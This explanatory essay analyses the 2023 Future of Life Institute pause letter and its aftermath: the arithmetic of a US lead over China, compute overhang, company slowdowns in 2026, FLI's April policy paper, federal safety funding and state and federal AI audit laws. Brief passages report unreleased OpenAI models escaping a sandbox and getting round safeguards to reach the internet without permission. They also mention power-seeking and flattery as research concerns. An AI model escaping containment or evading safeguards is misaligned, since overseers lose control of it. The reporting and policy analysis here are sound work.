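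If American laboratories are L months ahead and pause for P months while Chinese ones continue at full speed, the American lead falls to L − P months. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still lead, but one that is four months ahead falls behind. This is the worst case for a one-sided pause, because followers who copy published methods may slow down when the leader stops publishing new ones. The American chip controls of October 2022 also made very large training runs harder to arrange in China. As far as Epoch AI's estimates show, none of the models that came closest to a GPT-4 limit in 2023 was Chinese.

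The objection that China would catch up was not decisive against a six-month pause, although nobody could measure the American lead exactly. It is very strong against a long pause by the United States alone. Yudkowsky knew this, so he demanded a worldwide ban and wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. FLI asked for "all key actors" to take part but did not explain how to get Chinese laboratories to join.

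The benefit of a pause may also depend on its timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate, describes a "surgical pause" just before someone could build dangerous AI. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, make more progress when they can experiment on advanced models, so six months at that point would be worth more than six months in 2023. Stopping early uses up part of the lead over competitors while the models are still fairly weak. But the right moment is hard to recognise, and Yudkowsky thought a laboratory could miss it.

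### Chips and methods that keep improving

During a pause on training, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better methods. Laboratories could spend the six months filling their data centres with chips and testing ideas on small models, then begin a much larger training run on the day the pause ended. Abilities that would have arrived gradually would then arrive together, and people would have less time to notice trouble. AI researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

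How big would the jump be? Assume that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, near the top of the range that Epoch AI has estimated. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of 5ᵗ, so half a year gives

5^0.5 ≈ 2.24.

If the pause capped training runs at GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the runs that followed would use about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 2.2 times as much. That is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, although no pause had taken place. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is equivalent to more than five successive 2.2-fold increases.

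Better methods multiply this growth. If, for illustration, they tripled what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, the combined growth would be a factor of 15 a year.

| Length of pause | Growth in compute (5 times a year) | Growth including better methods (15 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Six months | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Two years | 25 | 225 |
| Five years | 3,125 | about 760,000 |

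The figures for long pauses are upper limits because much of the growth in compute comes from companies spending more, and they would probably spend less on chips if they could not train on them. Budgets also cannot grow fivefold every year for long.

The objection is minor for the six-month pause that FLI requested. At worst, the laboratories would have reached the same point by September as they would have without a pause, and everyone else would have had six months to study GPT-4. The objection is serious for a pause of several years, unless the limit on training tightens over time or is combined with limits on chips. Yudkowsky's plan included both, but a falling cap is demanding to enforce. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap that starts at GPT-4's level must fall to GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP in just under four years to keep capability constant. Inspectors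 would then have to monitor far more organisations, because far more can afford a training run of that size.

### Musk and other interested signatories

Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, thought the letter "smacks of hypocrisy". In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, he argued that its wording exactly fitted the position of OpenAI, which had the strongest model. He said a halt above GPT-4's level would let everyone else catch up, including companies whose employees had signed.

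Elon Musk was the obvious example. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. In early March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, he incorporated X.AI Corp., later known as xAI, in Nevada. His foundation had also given FLI about $4.2 million in 2021. PC Gamer described it as FLI's largest listed donor, although Vitalik Buterin's gift that year was worth well over a hundred times as much.

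Musk would have gained from a pause, so it is reasonable to discount his signature. But he did not write the letter, and many signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were academics with no comparable stake. Spinellis was also wrong about who a pause would have hurt. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Google, which was trying to catch up, was the only company with a training run that the limit would clearly have stopped. In any case, the signatories' motives are not evidence about whether the next model is dangerous.

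### The pauses of 2026

FLI later dropped the fixed period. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint about six months and does not restrict ordinary products, as LeCun would want. It also loses the one advantage of the 2023 demand, a limit that someone could convert into a FLOP threshold. No one knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so an inspector could not tell from the size of a training run whether it broke the ban.

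By 2026 people inside the industry were also calling for a slowdown. Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

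OpenAI had by then stopped some of its training. In August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which a laboratory tests a system, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that one type of training stopped for two weeks and the largest planned run waited until 28 August. In September OpenAI again halted work on its most powerful models after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

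Anthropic delayed its next model without an accident prompting it to. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pre-training the model. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic moved the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would delay it again if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by then. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

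In 2023 Ng said he saw no "realistic risk of AI escape", meaning escape by a machine clever enough to outwit billions of people. Nothing of that kind happened at OpenAI. But Ng had used the point to reject FLI's comparison with genetics, where laboratories take precautions because something might get out, and by 2026 AI laboratories faced that risk too.

Ng's view that slowing down was impractical also needs qualifying. Two leading companies stopped important work amid intense competition, and OpenAI said that this had put it at some disadvantage against its rivals, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Still, Anthropic's six weeks are less than a quarter of what FLI requested, and by the arithmetic above, the compute available for a frontier run would grow by only about 20% in that time. Each company also decided for itself when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. Nothing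 in these episodes indicates that laboratories would all stop together, or stay stopped for six months because outsiders asked.

Amodei does not believe voluntary measures are enough. He wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competition and investors. FLI had described the same problem in 2023.

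Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei's law would let regulators block a model that passes a certain level of capability without matching gains in safety. The law would not cap compute, and he suggested no values for the levels. OpenAI published a similar idea on the same day, an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. Both proposals resemble the second half of FLI's letter, in which stronger systems had to wait for proof of safety, but Amodei still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

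Critics have also revived Yudkowsky's complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development.

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check that it had paused. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the opinion blog Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. The one piece of indirect evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company had already told investors that it was delaying a new model for more than a month. A false statement there can bring legal penalties, so even this hostile blogger believes there was some delay.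 But securities law was not designed to verify pauses, and it cannot do so for a company that has no prospectus to file.

Outside evaluators could better verify a pause, since someone with roughly an employee's access could see whether a large training run had begun. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei wants every frontier company to give such evaluators that level of access. In 2023 no laboratory had offered anything comparable for a pause. Checking a foreign laboratory that is unwilling to admit evaluators is harder, and some researchers hope to use the chips themselves to do it.

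In 2023, critics accused the companies that were behind of wanting to stop the leader. In 2026, suspicion fell on the leaders instead, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether they were making a "strategic retreat". Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its listing eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is not evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

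### Trump and the talks with China

FLI's fallback in 2023 was for governments to impose a moratorium. President Trump has ruled out anything like it. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A federal pause would therefore need two thirds of both chambers of Congress to override his veto.

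After a summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. In its statement, Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The talks weaken the claim that China will not discuss the subject. But a government can report an accident without accepting any limit on what its laboratories train, so the dialogue is not evidence that China would stop if the United States did. The company pauses are not evidence of this either, because they lasted only weeks and left other American laboratories free to continue, so there was no American halt for China to respond to.

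Amodei and Lifland draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls on chip exports, and to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. If these measures lengthen the American lead, American laboratories can go slowly for longer without losing it.

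Lifland doubts that the lead could ever be long enough, because he expects the safety work to take many years and believes the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. He thinks the United States should pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless of what it was offered, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

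## The April 2023 policy paper

Three weeks after the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave governments more detailed recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause*, dated 12 April 2023 and last revised on 19 April. The paper is 14 pages long and names no individual authors. Its seven headline recommendations already appear in Stein-Perlman's (2023) *FLI report* of 15 April, so the revision did not change them.

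FLI wrote for policymakers in any country, though most of its examples come from the United States, Britain and the European Union. It wanted them to act "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". The paper's seven recommendations do not include the government-imposed moratorium that the letter had named as a fallback.

FLI claimed that its proposals "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts", but it cited no survey of their views on policy. In the one survey it did cite, nearly half of the AI experts who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. FLI did borrow much of its programme from others. It took certification from the EU's draft AI Act, the design of an AI agency from a 2021 proposal by the economist Anton Korinek, and ideas for monitoring compute from a British think tank and several Anthropic employees.

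Some of FLI's critics supported some of the proposals. Andrew Ng supported audits, for example, and the "Stochastic Parrots" authors supported watermarking. But Yann LeCun's objection to regulating research also applies to conditions on access to compute, so "consensus" was too strong a word for at least that recommendation.

FLI acknowledged in the paper's conclusion that governments might not be able to carry out the whole programme in six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they began the work. That is a fair reason for wanting a pause, though most of the recommendations need legislation or agency rules, which can take years.

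### The seven recommendations and the letter's list

1. Accredited independent auditors should certify high-risk and general-purpose systems before developers deploy them.
2. Governments should make access to large amounts of compute conditional on a risk assessment, and large sellers of chips and cloud computing should check who their customers are.
3. Each country should have an AI agency with the power to require impact assessments and act on the risks they reveal.
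4. Developers of general-purpose AI should be strictly liable for the harm it causes.
5. Governments should require watermarks in the models themselves, so that developers can trace leaked copies.
6. Governments should spend much more on technical safety research.
7. Governments should fund standards for telling real media from synthetic, and the law should make chatbots disclose that they are not human.

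The March letter also had seven items, but they differed slightly from the paper's. It mentioned model leaks only as something watermarking could help track. The April paper devoted a separate recommendation to leaks, citing Meta's LLaMA, a language model that had leaked online in early March.

FLI also dropped the letter's call for well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. FLI still warned in the paper's introduction that AI could destabilise labour markets and political institutions, but none of the seven recommendations deals with lost jobs, a worry that most of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study had raised.

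FLI became stricter on compute between the letter and the paper. It had first asked only for tracking, but now proposed denying large amounts of computing power to any developer who had not assessed the risks. It also became more lenient on safety, since a developer could get a certificate by showing that it had taken appropriate measures and disclosing any remaining risks "deemed tolerable". The seven recommendations apply the letter's standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" only to AI that helps a financial adviser, lawyer or other fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to put a client's interests first.

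### Certificates and conditions on compute

FLI proposed certification by an accredited auditor rather than a government licence, though people often describe the paper as a call for licensing AI developers. FLI used the word "licensing" only about the American export controls on chips.

The recommendation on compute is closer to a licence. FLI wanted chips to carry built-in software that could alert regulators to "unauthorized" training runs, which implies that somebody has the power to authorise them. But FLI made access to compute conditional on completing a risk assessment, and it did not name an official who would read the assessment or explain whether that official could reject it. If nobody could, a developer could submit a poor assessment and start training. FLI did not openly ask for licences until later.

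### Public money for safety research

FLI's sixth recommendation starts from the claim that private companies spend too little on making AI safe. As evidence, FLI noted that investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe and aligned with human intentions. It added that several leading companies had recently cut or abolished their "responsible AI" teams. FLI did not rely on the usual economic explanation, that a company pays the full cost of safety research while much of the benefit goes to the public and to its competitors.

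The figure of 100 came from an article in TIME. FLI conceded in a footnote that it was probably a lower bound and pointed to a directory with a much higher number. That directory overcounts, because it includes everyone at an organisation that does some safety work, even people who do none themselves. The count also depends on how safety work is defined. An engineer who makes a driverless car more reliable in snow works on a problem that FLI wanted governments to fund, but was probably not among the 100.

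FLI asked for more money in three fields:

- **Alignment** covers problems such as flattery, which a system may learn if its training rewards high scores from users, although its designers wanted it to help them.
- **Robustness and assurance** covers systems that keep working in unexpected conditions, and ways for operators to evaluate how well they perform. FLI was thinking mainly of AI with critical functions.
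- **Explainability and interpretability** is the study of how a model reaches its output. If researchers can follow the internal steps, they can better judge whether to trust the result.

FLI asked for a "significant increase" in funding without giving a sum. The only figure it gave was that at least 25% of resources should go to technical safety projects if governments built national AI laboratories like the proposed National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). A task force set up by Congress had published a plan for the NAIRR in January 2023, describing a shared pool of computing power, data and training for researchers who could not afford their own.

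The task force estimated that the NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A quarter of that is $650 million, or about $108 million a year. This is only a rough estimate of the cost of FLI's request, since researchers would have received much of the support as computing time.

### What Washington funded in 2023 and 2024

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, made the first large announcement after the paper. On 4 May 2023, NSF and its partners put $140 million into seven AI institutes, according to Akin's *New National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2023). Each would receive up to $20 million over five years, according to TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*.

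Little of this was what FLI had asked for. NSF listed only one of the seven institutes, TRAILS at the University of Maryland, under trustworthy AI, and TRAILS researchers study public participation and governance as well as technology. The others work on cyber defence, climate and farming, neuroscience, decisions in emergencies, and education. NSF had announced one of the seven in January, before the letter. FLI had complained in April that none of NSF's existing institutes worked specifically on the large-scale risks of powerful AI, and the new ones hardly changed that.

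A smaller NSF programme fitted much better. Under its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on AI systems that researchers could show to be safe. Applicants had to define in plain English what "safe" meant for their system and show, by mathematics or experiment, how far the system met that definition. NSF excluded projects that improved safety mainly by making a system more accurate, so applicants could not just relabel ordinary AI research. It welcomed work on the internal logic of models, which is FLI's third field.

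But NSF posted this call on 27 February 2023, more than three weeks before the date on the letter, so FLI cannot take credit for it. Some of the money was also private. Open Philanthropy, which had also funded FLI, recommended a $5 million grant to the programme.

NSF (2023) announced $10.9 million in awards on 31 October, the day after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The 11 projects NSF listed include safety monitors for robots, stress tests for self-driving software and safeguards for power grids. At most two are mainly about generative AI, the kind of system that prompted the letter.

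The awards were a tiny part of federal AI research. The trade outlet GovCIO reported that NSF spent more than $800 million on AI in fiscal year 2023, so $10.9 million is less than 1.4% of that year's total. But assuming a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the awards would pay for about 18 people for three years, a sizeable addition to a field of 100 researchers.

The NAIRR has had a slower start. Executive Order 14110 told NSF to launch a pilot, and NSF did so in January 2024, with companies contributing some of the computing power. The order did not reserve any share for safety. In July 2023 members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would give the NAIRR a permanent basis in law, but Congress had not passed it when the session ended in January 2025. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in the House that year.

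### The budget in 2026

In November 2023 the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models and develop ways of evaluating them. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

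Congress's 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, but only "up to" $10 million of that for the centre.

For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives $27 million, apparently because it leaves out about $0.9 million of routine adjustments. The money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for studies of Chinese models. It would also support the spread of American AI abroad, so only part of it matches what FLI had in mind.

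The same budget request would cut NSF's regular funding by $4.8 billion, to $4.0 billion, a loss of more than half for the largest federal funder of university computer science. Even if NSF protected its AI programmes, the extra $17 million for CAISI would be very small beside that cut. The administration has been more generous with AI as a tool for scientists. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported the pledge in July, along with an expected fall in overall federal research funding.

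Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that the House Science Committee had approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A separate discussion draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the trade blog Tech Jack Solutions. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill, and could provide much less.

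The closest match to FLI's three fields is AI Forge, a military research programme that NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in 2026. It covers interpretability, control, and robustness against deliberate attack. Control is related to alignment, but it aims to keep a system within limits that people can check, whether or not the system has learned the right goals. The organisers also want to lay the groundwork for human control of "future, more capable AI systems", which was FLI's central worry in 2023.

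AI Forge starts from the needs of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so its researchers may study battlefield systems before consumer chatbots. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) lists expected funding of $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to one year. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information, which invited universities to describe their abilities and awarded no money.

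The table sets these sums beside the rough price of FLI's 25%. It leaves out AI Forge, which has no published total.

| Money | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the planned NAIRR, FLI's proposed share | $650 million over six years | $108 million |
| NSF's seven AI institutes | $140 million over five years | $28 million |
| NSF's safety grants, as planned | $20 million over two years | $10 million |
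| CAISI, 2026 | up to $10 million | up to $10 million |
| CAISI, request for 2027 | $27–28 million | $27–28 million |

If most of the institutes' work does not count as safety research, the grants and CAISI come to between $10 million and $20 million in a typical year, roughly a tenth to a fifth of what FLI's share would have provided. The true figure is probably higher, because other agencies fund related work and some military research is secret. The $100 million a year in the House discussion draft would nearly reach FLI's level, though it would go to one testing centre rather than to researchers across the country.

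The Associated Press found in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, which outside researchers can build on only if they can read it. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems.

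## Independent audits and certification

FLI listed independent audits first among its seven recommendations. American companies and lawmakers have since adopted much of the auditing it proposed, but they have mostly not given auditors the power to block a release by refusing to certify it.

### What a developer would have to show

FLI wanted certificates for any AI system that was general-purpose, trained with large amounts of compute, or likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Its example of a system that affects rights was a credit-scoring program, which could discriminate against some ethnic groups. An examiner knows roughly what to look for in such a program, but general-purpose models are harder to examine because, as FLI pointed out, they can have abilities that nobody expected.

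These categories are very broad. FLI counted a system as general-purpose if it could do a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody had specifically trained it to do. A small language model that a graduate student trains on rented chips fits that definition as well as GPT-4 does. FLI set no minimum size and gave no figure for "large amounts of compute".

The auditor would run a range of tests on the system, including tests for weaponisation and unethical behaviour. On weaponisation, FLI pointed to OpenAI's own account of how GPT-4 might help someone build a weapon. On unethical behaviour, it cited MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that researchers had posted only six days before FLI's paper. The model plays text adventure games, and the researchers count how often it seeks power, harms other characters or breaks ethical rules. But a model's behaviour in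 these games may not predict its behaviour in real use, and FLI did not suggest a passing score.

To get a certificate, a developer would need to take appropriate measures, disclose the remaining risks, and have procedures for limiting the harm those risks could cause. For example, the developer of a chatbot that refuses 98% of requests for help with making poisons would explain the filter to the auditor, disclose that 2% of these requests get through, and describe how it finds and suspends the users who make them.

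Under FLI's proposal, only "tolerable" risks could remain, but FLI did not say who would decide what is tolerable. If the developer decides, certification has the same flaw FLI criticised in the NIST framework, which was that companies could "accept" risks to other people. FLI presumably meant the auditor to decide, but then a private firm would set the limit on risks to the public. FLI also wanted "accredited" auditors without naming a body to accredit them, though it suggested that international standards organisations could help write the standards.

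### Europe's conformity assessments

FLI took the idea of certification from the EU's draft AI Act, which called the procedure a "conformity assessment". European law already used it for products such as lifts and pacemakers. A manufacturer shows that its product meets the legal requirements, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it across the EU.

Under the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, an AI company would first check whether its system had a use listed as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. If so, the company would set up a process for managing risks, write technical documentation and have the system assessed against the Act's requirements. European standards bodies would turn those requirements into detailed specifications, which companies could follow as evidence of compliance. The company would have to repeat the assessment after any substantial change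 to the system.

For most of the listed uses, the company could carry out this assessment itself. The draft required an outside assessor, called a notified body, mainly for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and for products such as medical devices that already needed one. FLI acknowledged that the draft required independent assessors only "in some cases", so its own proposal was much stricter than the draft it was modeled on.

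The EU had a system for accreditation, in which a national authority vets each notified body and can withdraw its status. But the Commission's draft attached duties to a system's intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. That approach suits a credit-scoring program better than a chatbot with thousands of uses.

### Tests, auditors and fees

A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements and apply detailed rules on how to record a sale. AI auditors have no comparable rulebook. Panellists in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* complained that existing benchmarks are narrow and quickly become outdated, and that audits are expensive.

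Even a good test can't prove that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 ways of getting a model to help with a weapon, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no success would be

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 3 attempts in 1,000 would succeed. If users make a million attempts, up to 3,000 could get through. The estimate holds only if real attackers try the same kinds of tricks as the auditor, and they may be more inventive.

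Auditors can examine the company as well as the model. They can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether its security protects the model from theft, and whether anyone on the staff has the authority to stop a release. But a company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model if the procedures are poor.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the National Security Agency to review powerful models, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter because an examiner may need secret knowledge of weapons to judge how useful a model's advice on them is. The staff shortage is easier to fix. If a law creates demand for AI audits and gives firms a year or two to prepare,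 they will have a reason to train people. *Response to Coordinated Pausing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the four largest accounting firms are known for building expert teams to enter new technical markets.

According to the same post, if many auditors compete for clients, an AI company can choose the most lenient one, and the others may lower their standards to keep up. Accounting has had this problem. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before investors learned how much debt its accounts had hidden. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and limiting the consulting they could sell to companies they audited, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. A government could go further with AI by collecting the fees itself and assigning an auditor to each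 company.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A company can disagree with a bad audit and continue as before unless failing has some consequence. Under FLI's proposal, a developer that failed the audit wouldn't get a certificate and so couldn't release its system.

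### Federal inquiries and promises, 2023–2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department office that advises the president on communications policy, requested public comments on AI accountability on 11 April 2023. It asked how audits, assessments and certification could give people good reason to trust AI systems. FLI published a very similar recommendation a day later. The letter had been public for about two weeks, which is little time for a federal office to prepare an inquiry, so NTIA had probably begun work before the letter appeared.

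*U.S. Agency Calls for Audits of AI Systems to Hold Companies Accountable* (Ratnam, 2024) reports that NTIA received more than 1,400 comments. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published on 27 March 2024, describes accountability as a chain in which developers supply documents and access, independent evaluators use them to examine the system, and the findings lead to consequences through regulation or lawsuits. For example, a chatbot company might give an auditor its safety records, and a court might later use the auditor's report to decide whether the company had been careless.

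NTIA called for independent audits of high-risk systems. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) also recommended that the government work with companies and other interested groups on designing audits and standards for evaluating systems, which would have filled some of the gaps in FLI's proposal. NTIA wanted the government to "encourage and possibly require" such measures, but it only advises, and its report did not oblige any company to hire an auditor.

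The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had opposed the pause, objected to the report on the day it appeared. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the center's analyst Hodan Omaar argued that businesses should hire more AI developers, not "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology. The cost of audits would be a serious problem for the graduate student whom FLI's definition covers, but it is a weak objection to auditing a company that spends billions of dollars on a model.

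In the White House commitments of July 2023, seven developers promised to have both employees and outsiders "red-team" their models before release, which means acting as attackers to try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The promise covered dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. It applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. Each company could pick its own outsiders and release the model regardless of what the testers found. OpenAI had already had outside experts probe GPT-4, so the promise mostly continued its existing practice.

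President Biden went further in Executive Order 14110 that October. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, to make developers of the largest models tell the Commerce Department their red-team results and what they had done about the dangers they found. NIST was to write guidance on how to test. Reporting was a legal duty, but a company could meet it with tests by its own staff. The order did not allow officials to stop a release because of a worrying report. The duty ended with the order in January 2025.

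The AI Safety Institute inside NIST came closer to independent testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart examined OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, and they can hold security clearances. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the institute gave them findings and advice without the power to grant or refuse certification.

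The Trump administration kept government testing when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order to create a framework under which developers can let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, and participation is voluntary, as Newsday (2026) reported. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups were still asking Trump in September to publish the framework, without which outsiders could not tell what the government was checking.

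### Audit laws in the states

Two California bills from 2025 addressed the gaps in FLI's plan. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, the state would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that earned it would get a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would give companies a reason to accept an audit, but a lenient certifier could weaken the claims of people harmed by a model. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow standards of conduct, and would let the public report misconduct. Neither bill would require frontier developers to undergo an audit.

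Illinois became the first state to require independent AI audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification.

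*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state attorney general and the emergency management agency.

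The audit is weaker than it sounds. The developer writes much of the framework that the auditor checks it against, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has not yet agreed on any for frontier AI. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company the law covers. Because the audit is annual, a company may release several models between reports.

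Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* improves on FLI's proposal in one respect, by requiring a developer's framework to also cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. FLI wanted certificates only before deployment. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in August 2026 was unreleased, so it would not yet have needed a certificate.

### The FRONTIER Act

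On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal audit bill with four colleagues. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, much as in Illinois. The very largest would also need an "independent verification organisation", a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

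| | FLI's proposal | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Any with a general-purpose, high-compute or rights-affecting system | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
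| **What the auditor judges** | Whether measures against risk are appropriate | Whether the developer obeys the law | Whether the developer follows its framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| **Timing** | Before release | Every year from 2028 | Every year | At least every six months |
| **After a bad finding** | No certificate, so no release | Public report with recommendations | Public report with recommendations | Report to the Commerce Department with recommended fixes |

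The verifier would apply a standard that FLI never supplied, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits exceed the expected loss from a catastrophe. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $500 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500 million and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably tell these two cases apart, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgment. This standard is also far more permissive than the letter's "beyond a reasonable doubt", since it allows a large risk if the benefits are larger.

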